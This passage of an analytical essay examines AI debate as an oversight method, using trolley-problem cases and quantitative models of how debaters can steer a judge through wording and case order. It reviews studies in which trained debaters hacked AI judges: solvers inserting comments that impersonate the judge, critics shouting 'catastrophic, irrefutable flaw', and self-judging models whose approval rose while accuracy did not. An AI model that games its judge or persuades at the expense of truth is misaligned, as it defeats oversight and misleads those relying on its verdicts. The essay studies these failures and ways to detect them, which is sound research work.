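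Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But within each story the same side always spoke first, and there were only four stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Speaking first may be an advantage, or the stories where the accuser did so may have been easier to solve.

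So the evidence doesn't settle whether Alice should want to speak first or last, but it suggests that whoever runs the debate should keep speaking order from deciding the result. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, then prepared a second version of every debate with the speeches swapped. Writing at the same time gives each side a final speech that the other can't answer. Swapping the speeches also changes the order of the cases in them, so a judge who condemns turning the trolley in the Loop in only one version is showing an order effect. Testing this with human judges takes two people, because anyone who has read one version already knows the arguments in the other.

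If debaters choose their own positions, the judge may hear only one side. In the 2025 experiment, debaters who were given a description of their supposed judge often abandoned the view they had expressed earlier for one that would suit the judge. They rarely did so without a description. Where debaters pick their own answers, as in the original debate game, both may expect the judge to recoil from using a person's death to save others, and so both may argue that turning the trolley in the Loop is wrong. Neither would then retell the case as a rescue. Assigning the positions, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026, guarantees that the judge hears an opposing debater, although that debater may be arguing against its own view.

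In the same experiment, models also won more often when they defended positions they had held beforehand, which seems to favour honest debaters. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, already shared many of those positions. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whatever they wrote. A debater who defended the judge's existing view would then look persuasive without having argued any better.

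### From facts to cases

The accuracy gains in the factual debates probably don't carry over to intuitions about cases. One of the statements in the 2026 experiment was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Its defender could refute the other debater's claim that such aircraft never worked reliably by giving the judge a new fact, that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. When Alice and Bob dispute the Loop, the judge already has all the facts and both descriptions are true, so Alice can add another description or another reason, but no new fact that would show Bob's description to be false.

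Moral questions that depend on hidden facts are an exception. If Bob hints that the man on the bridge had ignored a warning, Alice can ask whether he had, and the debate can settle that fact before anyone asks for a verdict.

It is also unclear what would count as a correction when a question has no answer key. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 study partly for this reason, noting that a debate might change people's views on such questions without improving their judgment. If 8.6% more judges accepted turning the trolley after Bob used legal language, Alice's reply might undo that shift or push judges past the view they would have held on reflection.

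The evidence that presentation matters despite an opponent applies somewhat better here. The detective debates contained clues that a careful judge could use to resist a slanted speaker, but the slant still affected verdicts. A judge of the Loop has no such clues, so there is little reason to expect them to resist better. The size of the shift may differ, though, because Liu and colleagues changed how debaters argued about a story, while Bob changes the story itself.

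An experiment on the Loop could measure what a rival corrects without needing a known right answer. Some judges would read only Bob's version, some only Alice's, and some a full debate in which each debater responds to what the other wrote. Bob would speak first in some debates and Alice in others, and Alice would be allowed to use Footbridge in half of them. If retelling the case works as well as Druckman's results suggest, the gap between the effects of Bob's wording and Alice's should nearly disappear in the full debates. If the effect of a harsher case outlasts rebuttal, judges' approval should stay lower in the debates where Footbridge appeared, whatever Bob replied.

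## Why winning can reward presentation over truth

If rebuttal leaves some of the effect of presentation in place, a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to steer the judge. The strength of that reason, and whether it works against the truth, depend on how close the case is and on the material available to each side. A small model can illustrate this. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a debate about the Loop.

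### A model of one verdict

Let Alice be side A, arguing that it is wrong to turn the trolley in the Loop, and let Bob be side B. Suppose the judge picks Alice with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(s + a − b))).

Here s is the pull of the merits, or how strongly the judge would lean towards Alice after seeing every equivalent presentation of the case. The shift from Alice's presentation is a, and the shift from Bob's is b. All three are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks Alice. A total of 0 gives Alice a 50% chance, a total of 1 gives 73%, and a total of −1 gives 27%.

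Liu and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to their detective debates. Their shift of 8.6 percentage points is about 0.36 on this scale. The corrected estimate for wording, which would raise approval from 50% to 59%, is about 0.35. Shifts of a few tenths are therefore realistic.

To find what a slightly better presentation is worth, write x for s + a − b and differentiate:

dp/dx = exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x))² = p(1 − p).

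Since x is a plain sum, Alice gains p(1 − p) per unit of extra shift whether the shift comes from a better reason or a better choice of words, so a debater will put its effort wherever a shift is easiest to find. In an old philosophical dispute, both sides already know the main reasons, and a new one that would move a judge is hard to find, while a new wording takes seconds to write. A debater could therefore spend most of its spare effort on presentation even if reasons persuade the judge more than presentation does.

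The gain also depends on how close the case is. An extra shift of 0.1 takes Alice from 50% to 52.5% in an even case, but only from 95% to about 95.5% in a case she has nearly won, so steering gains her about five times as much in the even case. This fits the Reddit experiment, in which rewriting a post changed far more verdicts when nobody was clearly at fault.

### Choosing the best of sixteen versions

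Suppose Alice writes 16 accurate versions of the Loop and tests them on a model of the judge. The shifts they cause follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a version picked at random favours neither side on average. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.77 on average, so the best version has an expected shift of 1.77 × 0.3 = 0.53. If Bob doesn't search, Alice's chance in an even case rises from 50% to 63%.

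| Versions Alice tests | Expected shift of the best one | Alice's chance in an even case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 63% |
| 256 | 0.85 | 70% |

Testing more versions brings diminishing returns. Testing 256 versions instead of 16 raises the shift by only 60%, while doubling the standard deviation doubles it. A debater therefore gains more from a kind of presentation that moves judges a lot than from many small edits to one that barely moves them.

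The table assumes the test predicts the real judge perfectly. If the shifts measured in testing correlate with the real ones at only 0.5, the expected gain falls by half, to 0.26, and Alice's chance is about 57%. A debater trained against a fixed AI judge is closer to perfect prediction, since it can learn from that judge's verdicts.

These percentages, and the ones for unequal searches below, come from putting average shifts into the formula. Averaging the probability over every possible shift instead would change them by about 0.1 percentage points.

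### Noise and bias

If Bob also searches 16 versions with the same standard deviation, his best version is worth 0.53 on average too, so the two shifts cancel and an even case stays at 50%.

They don't cancel in every debate, though. The best of 16 versions varies from one search to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the difference between two such versions has a standard deviation of about 0.23. In roughly two-thirds of even cases, Alice's chance of winning will fall between 44% and 56%, depending on who happened to find the better wording. Her chance would not vary with the wording if the judge responded only to the merits.

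This noise does little harm on average. If the merits favour Alice by 1, equal searching by both debaters lowers her chance of winning from 73.1% to 72.9%. The result would be even noisier if each debater used one version at random, because the best of 16 varies less than a single draw. Larger amounts of noise matter more and help whoever is losing. A debater with a 12% chance of winning can raise it to about 16% by adding random swings with a standard deviation of 1. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, similarly expect that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose to make its outcome less predictable, as human players do in Go.

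Bias appears when one side has better material to search through. Suppose the merits slightly favour Bob, with s = −0.3, but Alice's versions have a standard deviation of 0.4 and Bob's only 0.2.

| What the debaters do | s + a − b | Chance that the judge picks Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither searches | −0.30 | 43% |
| Both search, standard deviation 0.3 each | −0.30 | 43% |
| Both search, 0.4 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob | 0.05 | 51% |
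| Only Alice searches, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.41 | 60% |

When the debaters have unequal material, the side that is weaker on the merits becomes a slight favourite, even though both searched equally hard and neither said anything false. Trolley debates could easily be unequal in this way, because presenting a harsher case first helps only Alice.

Debaters can also differ in skill. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis had AI models argue real appeal cases before AI judges, varying which model argued which side. According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and more than 90% in the most lopsided pairings. If the merits favored both advocates equally overall, those averages correspond to shifts of about 0.3 to 0.9 in log-odds. These shifts don't measure the effect of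 presentation alone, because some of the advantage must have come from better legal reasoning. Training a debater against a copy of itself removes most differences in skill, but not differences in the material available to each side.

Over thousands of debates, a learning system can average out noise such as lucky wordings, which favour the right answer about as often as the wrong one. A bias pushes the same way every time, so with more debates the system only learns more firmly that the favoured side wins.

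### The accuracy of the most persuasive answer

Kovařík and Carey propose judging a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A design promotes truth if the error stays small whenever both debaters play as well as possible. If the error is large, the design fails by this measure even if its debaters were honest or its judge was attentive.

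Most of their results concern a simplified version called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them, just as each move in the cat-and-dog game revealed a pixel. The judge updates correctly on every feature but hears only N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, and the best play leads to the truth. If it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible, even with truthful arguments and correct updating.

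One special case explains why the model above adds its terms together. When arguments are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule says that each one should move the judge's log-odds by

log(P(argument | Alice is right)/P(argument | Bob is right)).

The judge's final belief is the starting belief plus the sum of these terms. If Alice would describe the trolley as killing a man whether or not turning it is wrong, her wording is equally probable in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An ideal judge would therefore set a and b to zero. In the model, a and b measure how far a real judge departs from that ideal.

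Even with a and b at zero, a short debate can mislead the judge. Suppose Alice has three reasons, with strengths of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and Bob has five reasons worth 0.4 each. Together they favour Bob by 0.4, so the judge should give Alice a 40% chance of being right. But if each side may give only two reasons, Alice's best two add up to 1.5 and Bob's to 0.8, and the judge gives Alice 67%. This error comes from the reasons left out, so a wrong verdict doesn't by itself show that presentation misled the judge.

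Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the speaking order to detect problems without knowing the correct answer. Suppose the judge ends up 70% confident that Alice is right when she speaks last and 50% confident when Bob does. Whatever the correct confidence is, at least one of those figures must be off by 10 points or more. They conclude that if reversing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. They are mainly concerned that the last speaker can make bold claims that nobody will answer, but they note that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker.

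A debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong answer. The test detects errors that depend on who speaks when, but steering through the content of the speeches may not depend on that. In the example with three reasons against five, the totals are the same whoever speaks first. Alice's better stock of wordings could also still help her if the speaking order were reversed.

Their judge is also idealized in that it treats each argument as if nobody had selected it to persuade. They suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with false beliefs about how likely each possible world is, and they warn that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, as it might in software.

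### Errors a debater can find

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses it in "recursive" debates, where the debaters keep breaking a question into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues' account of the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. The relevant measure is the judge's performance on the worst claims a debater can bring about, because a debater looking for an advantage won't choose its claims at random.

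A judge who is usually right can still be misled often when a debater chooses which version of a case to present. Suppose a judge reacts wrongly to 5% of the possible versions, scattered at random. The judge will be right about a randomly chosen version 95% of the time. But a debater who can test 16 versions has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of finding at least one that misleads the judge.

One theoretical post on the Alignment Forum, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to cope with errors of this kind. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones, and looks for a protocol that still works. In ethics, ε would have to cover each wording of a question as well as each question. Wording alone may decide a tenth or more of the verdicts on contested cases, so it would be hard to call ε small there.

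### When a jury helps

Voudouris and co-workers suggest that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking. In the model, diversity matters because a large jury magnifies any lean its members share, including one produced by steering. The unequal search above raised Alice's chance with one judge from 43% to 51%. With 101 jurors who vote independently and no steering, Alice wins a majority only about 7% of the time, because the jurors lean slightly towards the better answer. If the debaters steer and every juror responds to the two presentations in the same way, she wins a majority about 60% of the time.

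If the same texts instead draw half the jurors towards Alice and push the other half away, her chance of a majority falls back to about 7%. A jury can therefore correct a bias if its members have different weaknesses, but adding members with the same weakness increases the bias's effect on the verdict.

Carro and colleagues tested juries on their scientific questions by combining the verdicts that people had reached on their own after reading a debate. By simple majority, the juries' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Single judges had reached 57.6%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

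AI panels gained less. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When seven judges built on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of copies of one model didn't improve, and when three copies had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels of copies they gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

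Different models can make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, on the LLMBar benchmark, the errors of AI jurors built on the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax. At 0.7, averaging seven jurors removes about as much random error as averaging 1.3 independent ones, because n jurors with correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent jurors. Mixing model families under the same prompt still did not make the errors independent. Discussion may add to the problem. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges who debated among themselves amplified their biases.

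For trolley cases, the main difficulty is finding jurors with different weaknesses. Philosophers, other academics and members of the public all respond to the order of cases in much the same way, so Alice could sway most of even a jury drawn from all three groups with the same opening. Showing half the jurors Switch first and half Footbridge first would do more to cancel the effect than mixing the jury, since it doesn't rely on the jurors to differ.

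### What debate has in its favour

The model also provides a strong argument for debate. Presentation overturns the merits only if the difference between a and b is larger than s and favors the side that is weaker on the merits. With a single adviser there is no b, so nothing offsets the effect of the adviser's search. In the unequal example, when only Alice searched, her chance of winning rose from 43% to 60%. Bob's reply brought it down to 51%, even though his material was only half as good. When the two sides have equally good material, any lead on the merits makes the right answer more likely to win than the wrong one.

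Honest reasons also persuade judges, and the side with the better case can find more of them. An extra reason worth 0.5 helps Alice almost as much as choosing the best of 16 wordings, and she can do both. People judge questions about scientific facts more accurately when they read debates about them, which suggests that reasons often outweigh presentation, at least where a reason can include a fact the judge didn't know.

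*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments on code and logic, advises checking whether a judge treats a critique as a prompt to verify something or simply as testimony. Most of the benefit in those experiments came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. In a debate about the Loop, a judge can't verify that turning the trolley is wrong, but can check a claim about the presentation, for example by reconsidering the case without Bob's third track.

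That gives Alice a way to win by exposing a trick. Because the game is zero-sum, whatever Bob loses when the judge sees through his presentation goes to Alice. Suppose that Bob's trick is worth a shift of g when it goes unnoticed and costs him c when the judge notices it, which happens with probability q. For small shifts, it pays on average only if

(1 − q)g > qc.

If being caught costs twice what the trick gains, the trick stops paying once judges notice it a third of the time.

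The detective debates give a less encouraging estimate. Judges voted for the rewritten side 48% of the time when they had identified it and 63% of the time when they had not. At those rates, about 87% of judges would have had to notice the rewriting to bring that side's share of the votes down to 50%, where rewriting gives a debater no advantage, and only 30% did. The estimate is rough, and an opponent who points out the trick might hurt the rewritten side more than a judge's private suspicion does.

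False accusations may also succeed, so Bob could lose votes for an ordinary description of the Loop. The penalty c would then discourage ordinary descriptions as well as tricks.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy. If the original claim is correct, Alice can always win by breaking it down honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules honestly. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob would have some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and that reply might be complicated to find. The new guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

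A guarantee about breaking claims down helps only if the judge can assess the smallest pieces reliably. In a debate about the Loop, the last piece is still the judge's reaction to a description, so an honest debater needs a good description as well as a correct breakdown. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports results from actual training, predicts that debaters will hack the judge by default unless something restricts them. One possible restriction, which follows from the model, is to have a neutral party write the description of each case and require both debaters to use it. This would shrink a and b, and debaters would have to put more of their effort into reasons. They would still choose which cases to raise, so Alice could still ask for Footbridge first.

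## What debaters learn when trained to win

A debater may never learn to steer a judge, even if doing so would help it win. The debaters in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, for example, followed instructions and received no training. A few teams have since trained models on a judge's verdicts, or repeatedly selected the models' most successful answers. Nearly all of these teams used questions with an answer key, so they could tell when the judge's verdict was wrong.

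### A solver and a critic

The most detailed results come from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from rewards that another model assigns. The model played both debaters, writing a solution as the solver and responding to it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate by voting eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training.

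Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the solver on the judge's votes alone, and with training it on the answer key.

| What decided the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the other two methods, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. This gain of two percentage points is modest, and it matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, so anyone training a model on questions without an answer key would not know when to stop.

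The solver without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations became more superficial, shrinking from 3,000 words to 500.

To measure judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the Matthews correlation coefficient):

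(TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 68 of those and 5 incorrect ones. The correlation is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 73 correct solutions and 20 incorrect ones, the correlation falls to 0.29, although 78 of its 100 verdicts are still right. In the experiment, this correlation declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

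### What the critic learned

The critic's standard instructions were to be an honest broker and to confirm a solution if it was correct. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost it votes. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which is useful, and to pick at ambiguities in the problem's wording. According to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic also used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

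These results came from trials that limited the length of critiques. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic came to win almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, though they may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. This is why Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

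A word limit would do little to prevent steering in a trolley debate. Both versions of the Loop given earlier are under 70 words, and Footbridge can be just as short. The limit worked on mathematics because it removed the specific weakness the critic had found.

The team doesn't expect the critic to be honest, and compares it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. After training, a developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic, so a critic that exaggerates may still have forced the solver to be careful. But this works only if exaggeration doesn't cause wrong answers to get more reward than right ones.

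One further test suggests that it is hard to reward honest persuasion directly. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for moving the judge towards the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when trained only to do that, so the difficulty apparently lay in persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

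### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that the solver became more accurate while judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it would first agree with the solution and then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

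A solver can learn from such a judge because it needs only a difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose harsh critiques make the judge reject 70% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so a correct solution is still six times as likely to win.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the problems. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve and judge most of the problems in its easier set, so the team restricted how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the models' parameters. The limit on critiques probably mattered too, since their own critic dominated without it. The two experiments therefore disagree less than they first appear to. In both, debate improved the solver's answers, and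 the critic exploited the judge when its critiques weren't limited enough.

Trolley cases give less reason to expect that training debaters to win will favor correct answers. Debaters can use harsh language against any solution, so correct ones may still have an advantage. But presenting Footbridge before Switch helps only the side that says diverting the trolley is wrong. If the same is true of Loop, a debater trained to choose its own answer would learn to say that turning the trolley is wrong, whether or not it is.

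### Picking the best of many attempts

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same pressures in 2026 without training a model. It sampled many answers to each question and favoured those that the judge scored most highly, a method called best-of-N. If a pool holds N answers and the judge ranks one of them r-th from the bottom, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

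With 50 answers and 10 draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, approximates stronger training. Arcadia Alignment applied the same procedure to the solver's rebuttals and to critiques, favouring the critiques that most damaged the solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the speeches, and weaker models judged them.

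The main experiments used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, so deeper debates resisted judge hacking better in most of these settings.

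Selecting the most damaging critiques gave about the same accuracy as using ordinary ones, but Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. One likely reason the results differ is that best-of-N chooses among attempts at a single question, while a model in training can carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks carried over in this way.

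Such tricks seem to transfer easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge transferred to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. Putting a harsher case first could be such a trick, because it has worked in stories about sharks and hospitals as well as trolleys.

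### Training without an opponent

An earlier experiment suggested that having an opponent changes what a model learns. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a small Llama 3 model debate questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to argue alone, for an answer that might be wrong, did not produce a similar gain.

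After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the model trained alone became repetitive. Rebuttal seems to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two speeches written independently. If the benefit came mostly from extra evidence, a debate about the Loop would help less, because the judge has already read the whole story.

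*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes training without an opponent. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the model answer with little reasoning. This matters because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a is accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap is

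a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

When the model could reason at length, it was right most of the time and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Judge hacking wasn't inevitable either. When the experiment was repeated with Google's Gemma 3, three of five training runs raised approval but not accuracy.

The Qwen3 model's wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in its training. Even when models from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. Arnesen and colleagues had earlier tested their debaters on a second judge and found that the same ones tended to win (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.51 for models trained to argue alone). They took this as a sign that the debaters had learned generally useful arguments. The Qwen3 result complicates that interpretation. A second judge may share the first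 one's weaknesses, so its agreement is poor evidence that a debater is right.

### Persuading people

Those judges were all AI models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the political views of 76,977 people in the UK, with no opposing speaker. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A Llama model then produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one.

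This selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, from 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. The selection method improved the most advanced models less, perhaps because their replies varied less, so there were fewer good ones to choose from. A debater choosing among versions of a case would face the same limit.

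Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. Models instructed to give facts and evidence were also more persuasive than models instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

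That is some comfort, because it suggests that models under pressure to persuade will add content first. But a thought experiment leaves little room for more content. Bob can't add twenty facts about the Loop without turning it into another case, so the same pressure would probably lead him to change how he presents it.

### Detecting judge hacking without an answer key

The judge in Zhou's experiment approved 94% of the answers, which would have looked like a success without an answer key. Hackenburg and colleagues had no answer key for their political questions, but they could check the claims the models made. In a debate about the Loop, someone could similarly check whether each debater describes the case accurately, but a debater who did so could still steer the judge.

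The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. This would help if the stronger judge noticed what the weaker one missed. In mathematics, Zhou found only a limited improvement. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters still accepted 77% of the wrong answers produced by the trained 4-billion-parameter model. The evidence from trolley cases is also discouraging, since philosophers showed order effects despite having more expertise than the other academics they were compared with.

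A better substitute is the earlier standard for a fair verdict, which is that it stays the same when the wording or order changes. The test has to use the debaters' latest speeches. The judge doesn't change during training, so its answers to a fixed set of test cases would stay much the same however skilled the debaters became at steering it.

1. Save a sample of debates from several stages of training.
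2. Have a neutral writer reword the cases in each debate, or reverse their order, while keeping every reason that the debaters gave.
3. Ask the judge for a verdict on both versions, without showing it the earlier verdict.
4. Ask again about some unchanged debates, to find out how often the judge is simply inconsistent.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 debates a second time, unchanged, and changes 50 of its verdicts. When the cases are reworded, it changes 80 verdicts early in training and 240 late in training. The excess over the baseline of 50 has grown from 30 to 190, which would suggest that the debaters have come to depend on presentation. This growth would be the same kind of evidence as the falling correlation in the mathematics experiment.

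The test also gives a minimum error rate. If the two versions are equivalent, 240 mismatches mean at least 240 of the 2,000 verdicts (12%) are wrong.

The true figure could be much higher, since stable verdicts can be wrong too. The test would also miss tricks that survive the rewriting, such as capital letters in the part of the speech that gives reasons. And if designers used the result as a reward, debaters might learn to pass the test without steering the judge any less. Zhou kept the answer key out of training for this reason, and the results of a swap test would have to be kept out too.

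Zhou also made the judge harder to fool by having it write down its own answer before using the solution. It then accepted only 1% of the wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer and check the solution had made little difference, and it still accepted 72%. A judge of the Loop could likewise record its reaction to a neutral description before the debate, much as Carro and colleagues asked people about scientific statements beforehand. But Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems alone, and the method backfired with a judge too weak to solve its task. There is no comparable evidence that a first reaction to the Loop is reliable. Recording one would show how far the debate moved the judge, and the swap test could then help show whether presentation was responsible.

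### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had AI debaters write or choose thought experiments for a judge. The closest is the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, whose models debated moral dilemmas, but the dilemmas came from existing collections and the debaters were not trained to win. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and dropped every one on which any model's answer changed when the question was paraphrased, which left 145. This filter suited their aim of finding out what the models believed, but it also removed questions on which wording was most likely to matter.

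An experiment to fill the gap could train debaters on disputed moral principles, such as whether it is ever permissible to kill one person as a means of saving others. Each debater would argue both sides equally often before a fixed AI judge, and its only reward would be winning. The researchers would train three groups:

- Debaters in the free group would choose the cases, write them and decide their order.
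- Debaters in the restricted group would choose only their arguments. A neutral writer would supply the cases, in random order.
- Debaters in the solo group would write their own cases but face no opponent.

Independent checkers would confirm that each description kept the stipulated facts. People who had not seen the debates would then judge samples from the start and end of training. Half would read the original text, and half would read a version with the same arguments but neutral descriptions and a random order of cases. The researchers could also neutralize only one side's text, much as Liu and colleagues rewrote one side at a time, to find out which debater depended more on presentation.

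The experiment would need many judges. The corrected estimate for the effect of a change of wording is 9 points. Two groups of about 480 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, between 50% and 59% approval, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the effect of presentation grew by 9 points during training would take four groups of about 960, or about 3,800 people in total. That is ten times as many as judged the detective debates, but a small fraction of the number in the political experiments.

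If debaters in the free group mainly learned better arguments, they should keep their gains when a neutral writer describes the cases. If they learned to steer the judge, they should lose much of their gains, and the restricted group should lose less. In that case, debaters arguing that an act is wrong should also increasingly open with a killing that most people condemn, and they should win more often in the free group than in the restricted one. Comparing the free and solo groups would show how much of the steering an opponent prevents.
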